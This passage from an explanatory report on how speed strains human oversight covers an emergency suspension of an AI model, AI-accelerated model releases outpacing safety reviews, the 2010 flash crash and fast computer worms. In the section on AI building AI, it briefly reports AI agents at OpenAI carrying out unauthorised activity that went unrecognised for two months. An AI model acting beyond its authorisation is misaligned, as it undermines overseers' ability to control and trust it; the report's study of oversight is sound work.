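The government therefore acted three days after the release, before the two sides had agreed on what the evidence meant. They reviewed it together over the next two weeks. In most of the failures described so far, people spent the valuable early minutes or days trying to understand the problem. Here, officials switched the system off first, which limits the harm if the danger is real but imposes an unnecessary burden if it isn't.

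The order was also unusually easy to carry out because Anthropic runs these models on its own computers and could end access for everybody. If a developer has published the numbers that make up a model, called its weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the developer can't shut those copies down even if ordered to. Even a response within hours, though fast for a government, is slow compared with software.

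The same part of the Commerce Department could be slow when it did not treat a matter as urgent. In October 2025, the chairmen of four congressional committees asked the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export rules, to act on several high-risk sectors. At a hearing the following July, a congressman asked why it had not done so (S&P Global, 2026).

### What slow procedure protects

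Some of the time officials take serves a purpose. The American Academy of Actuaries points out that regulators need time to learn about an innovation, and that they would waste much effort writing rules for one that soon failed. If they write rules too early, they may also regulate too much or too little. Public comment periods let people who know the technology point out mistakes, and appeals let the people affected challenge wrong or unfair decisions.

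The Fable 5 order is a fair test of this objection because the government skipped most of those steps. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Ordinary export licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

The letter had legal problems that reviewers might well have caught. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Gizmodo quoted a post by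 Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, who called the letter so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

Rozenshtein finds the legal basis more plausible, because the export rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, and a model's answers might contain such information. But he notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members doubted existing law was enough.

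The mistake, if it was one, harmed others besides Anthropic. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and security specialists complained in an open letter that defenders had lost a useful tool. One company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A court could do little in that time for users who had already lost access.

The government may still have been right not to wait. If Sacks was right about the danger, a month of consultation would have left a cyber weapon on public sale. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he did not accept that more regulation "equates to more national security". It is harder to say whether the government could have acted as quickly with the safeguards in place.

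Lawmakers can do the slow work of setting rules before an emergency. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for switching off AI models, and Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. Officials would debate beforehand what evidence justifies a suspension and who can review it, and could still suspend a model the same afternoon a problem arose. Courts already issue temporary restraining orders in roughly this way.

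The pacing problem limits this solution, since lawmakers have to write emergency powers for dangers they can foresee. The Commerce Department had to stretch an export rule to cover a chatbot, and the EU wrote its stop-button requirement before agents were common. A broader power would stay useful for longer, but it would leave more to the judgement of whoever holds it. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

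### When AI helps to build AI

Checking a model before its release would reduce the need for emergency powers afterwards. In the United States, an executive order from June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Whether 30 days is enough depends on how much there is to check and how soon the next model arrives.

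Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that new models will arrive at shorter and shorter intervals as developers use AI to build AI. They call having enough time to intervene "temporal capacity". If a developer replaces a model before the review is finished, even a supervisor with full access, real independence and legal authority will reach conclusions about a system that is no longer in use.

Suppose a laboratory releases a new model every three months, and one outside team needs four months to review each. If the team starts the first review on the release date and each later one as soon as it finishes the last, it falls further behind with every model.

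| | New model every 3 months | New model every 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| First review ends | 4 months after release | 4 months after release |
| Third review ends | 6 months after release | 9 months after release |
| Fifth review ends | 8 months after release | 14 months after release |

A second team would clear the backlog in the first column, because the two teams together could finish a review every two months. But each review would still take four months, so it would end a month after the next model had come out. Hiring more reviewers doesn't make a single review faster, so to finish in time, the reviewers have to work faster or the laboratory has to wait.

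Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether a laboratory is building up "review debt", meaning that it trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the previous one. They do not claim that a review must always take less time than training, and they accept that a review's length does not show how good it is. They propose that each laboratory publish in advance which checks it must complete before the next major step. Because they expect laboratories to game any such measure, for instance by starting the building clock late or defining the review too narrowly, they want an outside supervisor to keep the records.

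The paper cites an incident at OpenAI as evidence of the delay. Engineers there noticed some unauthorised activity by AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. That took two months inside a single company with full access to its own systems. The paper notes that one incident does not establish a general ratio between building and checking.

AI could speed up oversight as well as development, and the FCA already hopes to use AI agents to spot market abuse sooner. AI would help most with noticing and investigating problems, because much of that work is going through records. It would help less with a public consultation or an appeal, because the people affected need time to understand a decision and respond to it.

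## Did speed cause the flash crash of 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either move. Journalists were calling it the "flash crash" that same afternoon (Borch, 2016, *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*). The term now covers any very fast fall in market prices that largely reverses within minutes. Researchers still disagree about what caused the 2010 crash and how much speed mattered, though people often cite it as proof that machines can act too fast for their supervisors to keep up.

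### A sale with no price limit

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by CFTC and SEC staff. Investors were already nervous that day because of the debt crisis in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) names the company as Waddell & Reed.

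An E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Buyer and seller agree on a price now and settle the difference in cash on a fixed date, so the seller gains if the index has fallen by then. The fund company owned a large portfolio of shares and sold E-Minis as a hedge, so that a gain on the contracts would make up for a loss on the shares. Hedging this way was normal, but no trader had changed its E-Mini position by so much in one day since the start of the year.

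The company left the selling to an algorithm, a program that splits a large order into many small ones. It was set to sell at 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. According to the official report, the same company had made a sale of this size within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

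| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The algorithm starts selling |
| About 2:42 | The E-Mini price begins to fall steeply |
| 2:45:28 | The E-Mini is down 5.1% since 2:32, and the exchange pauses trading in it |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
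| 3:08 | The E-Mini is almost back to its level before the fall |

### How selling led to more selling

At first, the algorithm found enough buyers. Some wanted to keep the contracts, and others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-Minis while selling the matching shares, which passed the selling pressure to the stock market. The rest were intermediaries, who buy from one trader to sell to another soon afterwards. The fastest intermediaries are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second.

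Intermediaries try to keep their positions small, because they lose money if the price moves against them. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, revised until 2017) used records of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which account made it. The intermediaries' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000, so others had to take most of them, and too few buyers willing to keep them arrived in those 13 minutes.

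Meanwhile, the high-frequency traders sold contracts to one another. According to the official report, in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The report compares this to a game of hot potato. Each trade counted as volume, which the algorithm used to decide how much to sell.

This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as its input and affects what it does next. A simplified version is:

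volume this minute = *B* + 0.09 × *m* × volume last minute

*B* is the trading volume unrelated to the sale. *m* is the number of trades that result from each contract the algorithm sells, counting the first sale. If a contract passes through four intermediaries before it reaches a buyer who keeps it, *m* is 5. The loop gain, 0.09 × *m*, is the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied on each trip round the loop. The table uses an invented value for *B* of 10,000 contracts a minute.

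| Trades per contract sold (*m*) | Loop gain | Volume per minute settles at | Algorithm then sells per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | Never settles | More every minute |

With few resales, the loop has little effect. With ten trades per contract, the same instruction makes the algorithm sell nine times as fast as with one, and beyond about eleven the selling grows until something else stops it. The real market was more complicated, because *m* changed from minute to minute and frightened investors were also adding volume. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. At a fixed 9%, that alone would make the algorithm sell nearly eight times as fast, regardless of what had raised the volume.

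The rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling, but its ability to do so depended on liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell without moving the price much. At 2:45:28, trading was extremely heavy, yet the remaining offers to buy on the exchange totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

### Five seconds without trading

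The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-Minis trade, had an automatic safeguard against this kind of fall. Many investors place stop orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. If the exchange's computer calculates that a chain of these orders would move the E-Mini by more than six index points, roughly half a percent, the exchange stops trading for five seconds. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then sets a new starting price by auction, as it does each morning.

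Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out why the market was falling, but the pause didn't require anyone to know the cause. While it lasted, buyers could enter orders but sellers could not push the price any lower, and the price rose soon after trading resumed. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of such pauses in the 2014 version of their paper.

Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share, started to arrive late at almost the moment the crash began. The delay grew until it reached 90 seconds, when the rules required a label marking the reports as late. The recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned once they could tell from the label which prices were old. Alternatively,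 the delay may only have been a result of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not enough on its own.

The pause also covered only the E-Mini. Many individual shares kept falling after 2:45, partly because the firms that normally buy and sell them had stopped. According to the official report, these firms' programs had shut themselves off when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Staff needed minutes to decide whether to resume trading, and orders to sell kept arriving in the meantime. Some of these orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that a firm posts when it has to quote a price but doesn't want to trade. Trades at stub quotes are why Accenture shares sold for a cent and another company's shares briefly sold for almost $100,000.

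More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before. The exchanges later cancelled these trades as "clearly erroneous", but let trades below the 60% threshold stand, including sales at half price.

### Competing explanations

The official report starts from the large sale, but other researchers examined why the buyers left. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara studied the balance of buying and selling earlier in the day. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, studied the links between markets. In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a London futures trader, had also contributed to the crash.

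| Account | Evidence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Official report | Trading records and summaries of waiting orders | A large sale, paced by volume alone, in a thin market |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Every E-Mini trade over four days, by account | A sale too large for intermediaries, made worse by high-frequency traders |
| Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara | E-Mini trades | One-sided trading that drove liquidity providers away |
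| Menkveld and Yueshen | Waiting orders every 25 milliseconds, and the seller's own records | A break in the link between futures and shares |
| US government | Expert analysis of waiting orders | Sarao's deceptive sell orders |
| Aldrich and colleagues | All waiting orders, at every millisecond | Supports the official account and doubts the case against Sarao |

The first two accounts are not independent. The official report drew on an early version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, all of whom had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors. Aldrich and colleagues give the official account more independent support, but claim only that it is consistent with the data.

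The size of the sale cannot be the whole explanation. Following the same instruction throughout, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the other 40,000 after it had started to rise. This shows that the willingness of others to buy mattered at least as much as the sale. The CME also objected that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, though that figure understates the sale's importance because much of the volume consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

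Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller's algorithm never forced the price down because it only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's records, found that about half its orders worked this way and the rest were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara suggest why buyers might have become scarce. They divide trading into batches of equal volume and measure how one-sided each batch is. If a batch contains 1,000 trades of one contract each, and sellers started 800 of them and buyers 200, the imbalance is 600 out of 1,000, or 0.6. A high average over recent batches is a sign to liquidity providers, the firms that post standing offers to buy and sell, that other traders may know something they don't. A firm that keeps buying from better-informed sellers loses money, so it withdraws.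 Kirilenko and colleagues summarise the research as finding abnormal levels of this "order-flow toxicity" in the hours before the crash. On this account, the market became fragile over hours, slowly enough for people to notice, but the account doesn't explain why prices collapsed at 2:42 and not an hour earlier.

Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation is that arbitrage between the E-Mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. Normally, if the E-Mini becomes cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy the E-Mini and sell SPY until the prices match, which gives E-Mini sellers access to buyers in the stock market. Without arbitrage, E-Mini sellers would have had only the buyers in their own market, and there were hardly any left.

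Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in 2014 that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". When only a few offers to buy remained at the best price, these traders often used their speed to sell to those buyers first, leaving slower traders to accept the next price down. In calm markets this makes a price change happen a few milliseconds earlier, but in a falling market with few buyers it can deepen the fall.

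The 2017 version instead emphasizes that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, whereas slower market makers did. The high-frequency traders could still have done harm, because trading that is harmless on an ordinary day may be harmful when buyers are scarce. Kirilenko and colleagues also suspected that high-frequency trading makes it more expensive for slower firms to stay in the market. They could not measure this cost because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

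Prosecutors accused Sarao of "spoofing", which means placing orders without intending to trade, to mislead others about supply and demand. He had placed large sell orders at prices too high for anyone to accept. British police arrested him in April 2015, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing in November 2016, but his plea does not establish whether he helped cause the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that sell orders far from the current price piled up in the hour before the crash, but that on other days they tested, such orders had little or no effect on later prices. They could not rule out that some trading program reacted to the orders before the crash, but concluded that nobody, including Sarao, could have foreseen that a crash would result.

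These explanations are partly compatible. One-sided trading could leave a market short of buyers before a large sale arrives, and the market could then lose its link to buyers elsewhere. In *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement on the official report, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit". None of the explanations requires a machine to have malfunctioned. The algorithm followed its instructions exactly, like the bottle factory in Wiener's example.

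### A slower crash in 1962

US share prices had fallen sharply and recovered before computers did any trading. On Monday 28 May 1962, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 5.7%. It regained most of the loss on Tuesday and the rest on Thursday, after a holiday on Wednesday. Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange handled the orders in person. The ticker, which printed the price of each trade for investors elsewhere, ran more than an hour late, so many people were selling without knowing the current price.

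The 1962 fall was about as large as the one in 2010, and in both cases price reports fell behind trading. In 2010 a delay of 90 seconds may have been enough to frighten traders who usually worked in milliseconds. In 1962 people tolerated much longer delays, but an hour was too long. The effect of a delay probably depends on how long it is compared with how fast prices move.

The 1962 break shows that a market can crash and recover without fast machines. Machines may still have made a difference in 2010, since the earlier market had been falling for months and the two crashes may have started for different reasons. The clearest difference is that investors in 1962 had a night to think between the fall and the recovery, whereas in 2010 both were over within about 36 minutes.

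### Did speed cause it, worsen it or make it unstoppable?

The best evidence that speed caused the crash is the seller's earlier sale, which took more than five hours, while the algorithm took 20 minutes. If buyers who meant to hold the contracts were willing to take 1,000 a minute at close to the current price, they would need 75 minutes to absorb the 75,000 that the algorithm sold in 20, so a slower sale might never have started the crash.

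However, a broker with a telephone could also have sold too much in 20 minutes. The algorithm also had no price limit, while the earlier sale had used programs that took price into account, so comparing the two sales cannot show how much of the damage came from speed and how much from the missing limit. A program that sold just as quickly but stopped after a 2% fall would have done much less damage.

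Extremely fast communication alone was not enough to cause a crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when the CME handled more messages than on any previous day. Markets were under stress on both days and the E-Mini followed a similar path for much of the hour, but it plunged and rebounded only in 2010. In their simulation, the chance of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders using up the offers to buy to slower investors who trade on what they think companies are worth, so adding fast traders is as dangerous as losing slow investors.

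Speed probably made the crash worse. The rapid resales raised the trading volume that the algorithm followed, high-frequency traders filled the last buy orders before slower traders could, and the disruption spread to hundreds of other securities within minutes. Nobody has a good estimate of how much smaller the fall would have been without these effects.

It is harder to argue that people could not have stopped the crash. The seller had 13 minutes before the pause, and the steepest part of the fall took up only the last three or four. Somebody watching the price could have switched off the algorithm without understanding hot-potato trading, just as Knight Capital could have disconnected its router. But nobody was in charge of the market as a whole. The exchange could halt one contract, and each firm could stop its own programs, but when many firms stopped theirs at once, they made the shortage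 of buyers worse.

The harm was also easier to undo than in most fast failures. Prices recovered by themselves, the exchanges cancelled the worst trades, and the main indices closed about 3% down on a day that had started badly. Borch argues that the real economic effects were limited and much less serious than those of the 1987 crash. He thinks the flash crash gets so much attention partly because it fits older fears about technology and herd behaviour.

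### Price spikes too short for people

The claim that people could not have responded in time fits some much smaller events better. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted a jump when a share's price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 jumps, or about a dozen per trading day.

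These events are over before anyone can respond. Johnson and colleagues point out that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. They also found that the statistics change at about this timescale. Events longer than a second follow a power law, a regular relation between the size of a price move and how often it occurs, which also describes slower markets. The relation breaks down when the analysis includes shorter events. The researchers interpret this as a switch from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase", in which many programs rely on a few simple strategies and so crowd into the same trade.

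*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) blames the rules for routing orders between exchanges instead. US regulations protect the best price on each exchange, but not the worse prices behind it. A trader generally can't accept a worse price on one exchange while ignoring the best price on another. But a trader in a hurry can send an "intermarket sweep order", which uses up offer after offer on one exchange, as long as the trader also sends orders for the best price on every other exchange. The price on the first exchange then collapses even though the others still have reasonable offers.

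On 7 October 2008, for example, shares in Goldman Sachs fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 were marked as coming from sweep orders. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 such events from four volatile months. They attributed 67.85% to sweep orders and 4.64% to exchanges' automatic routing, and could not classify the remaining 27.51%.

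Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause on the grounds that upward spikes were about as common as crashes. That is a good argument against blaming a rule that applies only to falling prices, but it doesn't count against Golub and colleagues' explanation, because a buyer can sweep an exchange as easily as a seller can. Golub and colleagues' own sample contained 2,760 upward events and 2,380 downward ones. It covered four unusually turbulent months, however, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary trading.

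Later work also casts doubt on a chain reaction between programs. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) proposed that an event didn't need feedback between algorithms if a single trade accounts for most of the price move. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, report that 60% of the events in 2007 and 2008 were each triggered by a single large market order. In 100 heavily traded shares, they found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 happened on one day, including 444 in American Airlines shares during a burst of speculative buying.

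In both years, the gap between the best buy and sell offers tended to widen before an event began, which is a sign of low liquidity. The largest jumps also tended to involve little trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that brief shortages of offers explain many of these events better than rapid reactions between machines do, and that a person or a program could set one off by cancelling offers or placing a large order. They didn't have the full record of waiting orders, and they don't rule out other causes.

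A person therefore can't interrupt one of these spikes, even if speed didn't start it. In the damage formula, the response time is far longer than the event, but the ceiling on harm is usually low because each spike involves one share and few trades. Someone who sells at the bottom still loses money, and Golub and colleagues found that trading conditions in the share tended to be worse afterwards.

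## Why could people not stop the fastest computer worms?

Some computer worms have spread too fast for people to stop, just as a half-second price spike ends before anyone can interrupt it. Each spike usually does little harm, but some worms have reached hundreds of thousands of machines. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without human help, whereas a virus spreads only when a person does something, such as opening an infected file.

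People had several hours to notice the first malicious worm that caused widespread trouble. *Code-Red*, a 2002 study of a later worm by Moore, Shannon and claffy, recounts that Robert Morris released his program at 6 p.m. on 2 November 1988. Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted a public warning at 12:34 a.m. the next day. By 2003, a worm could infect most of its targets in ten minutes.

### How a worm grows

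A worm exploits a flaw in widely used software. In the simplest kind, each infected machine tries network addresses at random and infects any machine it reaches that has the flaw, and the new machine then does the same. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described this growth with an equation that epidemiologists already used for diseases:

d*a*/d*t* = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

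*a* is the share of vulnerable machines the worm has infected, and d*a*/d*t* is how fast that share is growing. *K* is the number of victims one infected machine finds per minute or per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected.

Early in an outbreak, 1 − *a* is close to 1, so twice as many infected machines find twice as many new victims, and the infection grows exponentially. Once the worm has infected 90% of the vulnerable machines, nine in ten of those it reaches already have it, so each copy finds new victims at only a tenth of the original rate. The number of infected machines therefore rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off.

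*K* depends on more than the worm's design. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), express it as:

*K* = *r* × *N* ÷ 4.3 billion

In this formula, *r* is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per unit of time, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 4.3 billion is the number of possible internet addresses at the time. If administrators repair half of the vulnerable machines before an outbreak, the worm can infect only half as many machines and spreads half as fast.

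### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. The first version spread slowly because of a programming mistake, but a corrected one appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. By midnight it had infected more than 359,000 machines, with infections peaking at over 2,000 a minute. It then stopped spreading, as its author had programmed it to do at that hour.

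The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began attacking Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. By their estimate, the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about every 37 minutes for the Code Red worm.

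Code Red and Slammer both tried addresses at random, but Code Red had to wait for each address to reply, or for the attempt to time out, before it could move on. Slammer sent a complete copy of itself to each address and moved on without waiting, so its speed was limited only by bandwidth, the rate at which a machine's connection can carry data. Estimates for Code Red range from about 6 to 11 addresses a second per infected machine, while Slammer averaged about 4,000 in its early growth.

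If each worm had started on one machine and kept doubling at its initial rate, it would have grown as follows.

| Infected machines | Doublings needed | Slammer | Code Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 56 seconds | 4.1 hours |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 85 seconds | 6.1 hours |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 1.9 minutes | 8.2 hours |
| 75,000 | 16.2 | 2.3 minutes | 10.0 hours |
| 359,000 | 18.5 | – | 11.4 hours |

A worm is hardest to notice early in its spread, when stopping it would help most. On these figures, Slammer would have infected only about 130 machines after one minute, too few for almost anyone to notice. A minute later it would have infected nearly 18,000.

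The published doubling times are probably a little too long. Moore and colleagues derive Slammer's 8.5 seconds from an estimate that each infected machine found about seven victims a minute. Dividing 60 seconds by seven gives the average time a machine took to find one victim, but new victims start spreading the worm immediately, so under the equation the number of infected machines doubles in about 6 seconds. Similarly, Staniford and colleagues estimate that each machine infected with Code Red found 1.8 victims an hour, which implies a doubling time of 23 minutes instead of 37. With the shorter times, Slammer would have reached 75,000 machines in about 1.6 minutes and Code Red 359,000 in about seven hours.

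The real outbreaks took longer than the simple model predicts. Running out of targets explains only a small part of Slammer's delay, since it adds about half a minute to the time the worm would need to reach 90% of them. Congestion mattered more, because the infected machines sent so much traffic that they filled their shared connections and some networks failed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* reports that the growth matched the model for only about the first 40 seconds. After about three minutes, the worm was trying 55 million addresses a second across the internet, and there was little bandwidth left for more. Code Red's growth slowed as it ran out of vulnerable machines, and a few owners disconnected or repaired theirs during the day.

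Slammer may also have started more slowly than assumed in the table. In a message quoted on a mailing list for network operators, David Moore, one of the researchers who measured the worm, said that the first infected machines might have needed up to an hour to find the next victim if they had slow connections. He doubted that anybody would have found so little traffic suspicious at the time. Someone replied on the list that an operator could have seen early signs, such as a sudden jump in the size of traffic records, but also thought it unlikely that a security company had spotted the worm in advance.

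### What people managed to do about Slammer

Network operators responded to the Slammer worm quickly by human standards. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour. Weaver and colleagues say that a substantial response took two to three hours, on Friday night US time. In both accounts, the blocking came too late to limit the number of infections. Weaver and colleagues estimate that defenders had 30 seconds to a minute to act usefully.

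Blocking the traffic still reduced the harm, because Slammer did its damage by clogging networks and knocking out database servers. It had no code to steal or destroy anything. Airlines cancelled flights, some Bank of America cash machines failed, and emergency operators in Bellevue, Washington, could not use their data-entry terminals. Network operators could clear the congestion hours after the infections were complete. If the worm had erased data on arrival, blocking its traffic would have achieved much less.

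The operators were also lucky that Slammer's traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few essential services needed. If the worm had spread through the channel used for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm itself.

A fast worm could also be harder to detect if it stopped scanning after it spread. Slammer was noticed because it kept scanning for vulnerable machines when hardly any were left to infect. Moore and colleagues estimate that if it had stopped after ten minutes, investigators would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

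### How soon would defenders have to act?

Staniford and colleagues predicted worms of this kind in August 2002, about five months before Slammer. They described techniques that no worm had yet used, and argued that a worm that combined two of them could infect most of its targets in between a few minutes and an hour. They called this a "Warhol worm", after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame. They thought that an author who prepared more could reduce the time to tens of seconds, which would make any human response impossible. At the time, specialists usually identified new worms by discussing them on mailing lists, which took hours at best.

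The paper proposed a public body modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with automatic sensors across the internet and the means to block an outbreak. It left open who would control the system and who would pay if it blocked legitimate traffic. Slides by Stefan Savage, another of the Slammer researchers, describe a later government-funded centre for "internet epidemiology", led partly by Paxson and Weaver, which studied automatic defences. The centre was a research project with about 15 other staff and students, not the operational body the paper had proposed.

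*Internet Quarantine* tested how fast such a defence would have to be. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine making ten attempts a second to spread the worm. They counted the defence as fully effective if the worm had infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours. Chance strongly affects a worm's early spread, so they ran each simulation at least 100 times and required the defence to succeed in 95% of runs.

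Researchers used simulations to compare two defences. The first was a blacklist of infected machines, whose traffic every other machine then blocks. Each infected machine has to be listed before it infects another, and this defence failed unless it reacted within 20 minutes. The second was a filter that recognises the worm. Defenders had up to two hours to use it, because one description of the worm is enough to block every copy.

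Faster worms left much less time. The filter had to react within about two minutes to a worm making 1,000 attempts a second. Slammer averaged four times that rate, although it had fewer machines to find. In the doubling model above, it would have reached 750 machines, 1% of its 75,000 victims, after about 81 seconds. That is close to Weaver and colleagues' estimate of the time available, and far less than the hours specialists needed to identify a worm by email.

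These limits assume that every machine on the internet receives the warning and uses the defence at once. Moore and colleagues then dropped that assumption and let only some networks block the worm. For a worm like Code Red and a filter that reacted in two hours:

- with three-quarters of customer networks taking part, the worm could still infect over 25% of vulnerable machines;
- with the 20 largest internet providers taking part instead, it infected a minority;
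- with the 40 largest, it infected less than 5%.

The large providers contain worms better because most traffic between other networks passes through them. But a much faster worm, making 100 attempts a second, reached about 18% of its targets even when the 100 largest providers reacted in under a second and blocked roughly 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines. It kept spreading along the paths that stayed open.

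A fast response is necessary against a fast worm, but it can fail if it covers too little of the network. Around a hundred competing companies would have to install the filters in advance and agree on what to block. The simulations probably understate the difficulty, because in them the filter always recognises the worm and the worm is never disguised.

### WannaCry, 12 May 2017

WannaCry spread more slowly than Slammer, and a person did stop it on its first day. It was a worm that carried ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the official audit of how the attack affected England's National Health Service (NHS).

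| Time on 12 May | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | The attack begins |
| About 2:30 p.m. | A British security researcher returns from lunch to a flood of reports from the NHS |
| 4:00 p.m. | NHS England declares a major incident |
| About 4:30 p.m., or that evening | The researcher registers a web address found in the worm |
| 6:45 p.m. | NHS England puts its emergency plans into effect |

The researcher was Marcus Hutchins, who was supposed to be on holiday that week. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, which he wrote as MalwareTech (2017), says he checked a site for sharing news of threats at about 10 a.m. Pixel Envy's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Ransomware Attack* quotes him as saying he saw nothing significant there until he came back after lunch. Silicon UK's *How One Security Reseacher Stopped WannaCry Ransomware Attack* says the registration happened at about 4:30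 p.m., but the audit says it happened in the evening.

Hutchins registered the address to track the worm, as security researchers routinely do with malicious software. He did not know that WannaCry checked whether the address was active before doing any damage, and shut down if it was. TechCentral quotes him as saying "we didn't know that we'd stopped it". Between 5,000 and 6,000 systems contacted the address almost immediately, and 200,000 had within an hour.

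Hutchins therefore stopped the worm before he understood it. Registering one address affected every copy that could reach it, so he did not have to find the infected machines or ask their owners to do anything. But this worked only because the worm's author had built in a switch. Slammer had no such switch, and the author of a later version of WannaCry could have left it out. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the firm stopped a new version three days later by registering a different address, and Sophos says that the same method worked on a small number of other variants.

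The NHS was much less prepared. The Department of Health had a plan for cyber attacks but had never tested it locally, so it was not immediately clear who should lead. Some hospitals reported the attack to the local police. Many had lost email, either to the worm or because they had shut it down as a precaution, and staff exchanged information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

Precautions against the worm caused disruption too. The worm locked 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, out of some of their devices. Another 46 were not locked out but still reported disruption, for example because they had turned off their own systems when no central advice arrived in time. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Without early instructions, managers had to choose between risking infection and interrupting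 care themselves.

### The months before an outbreak

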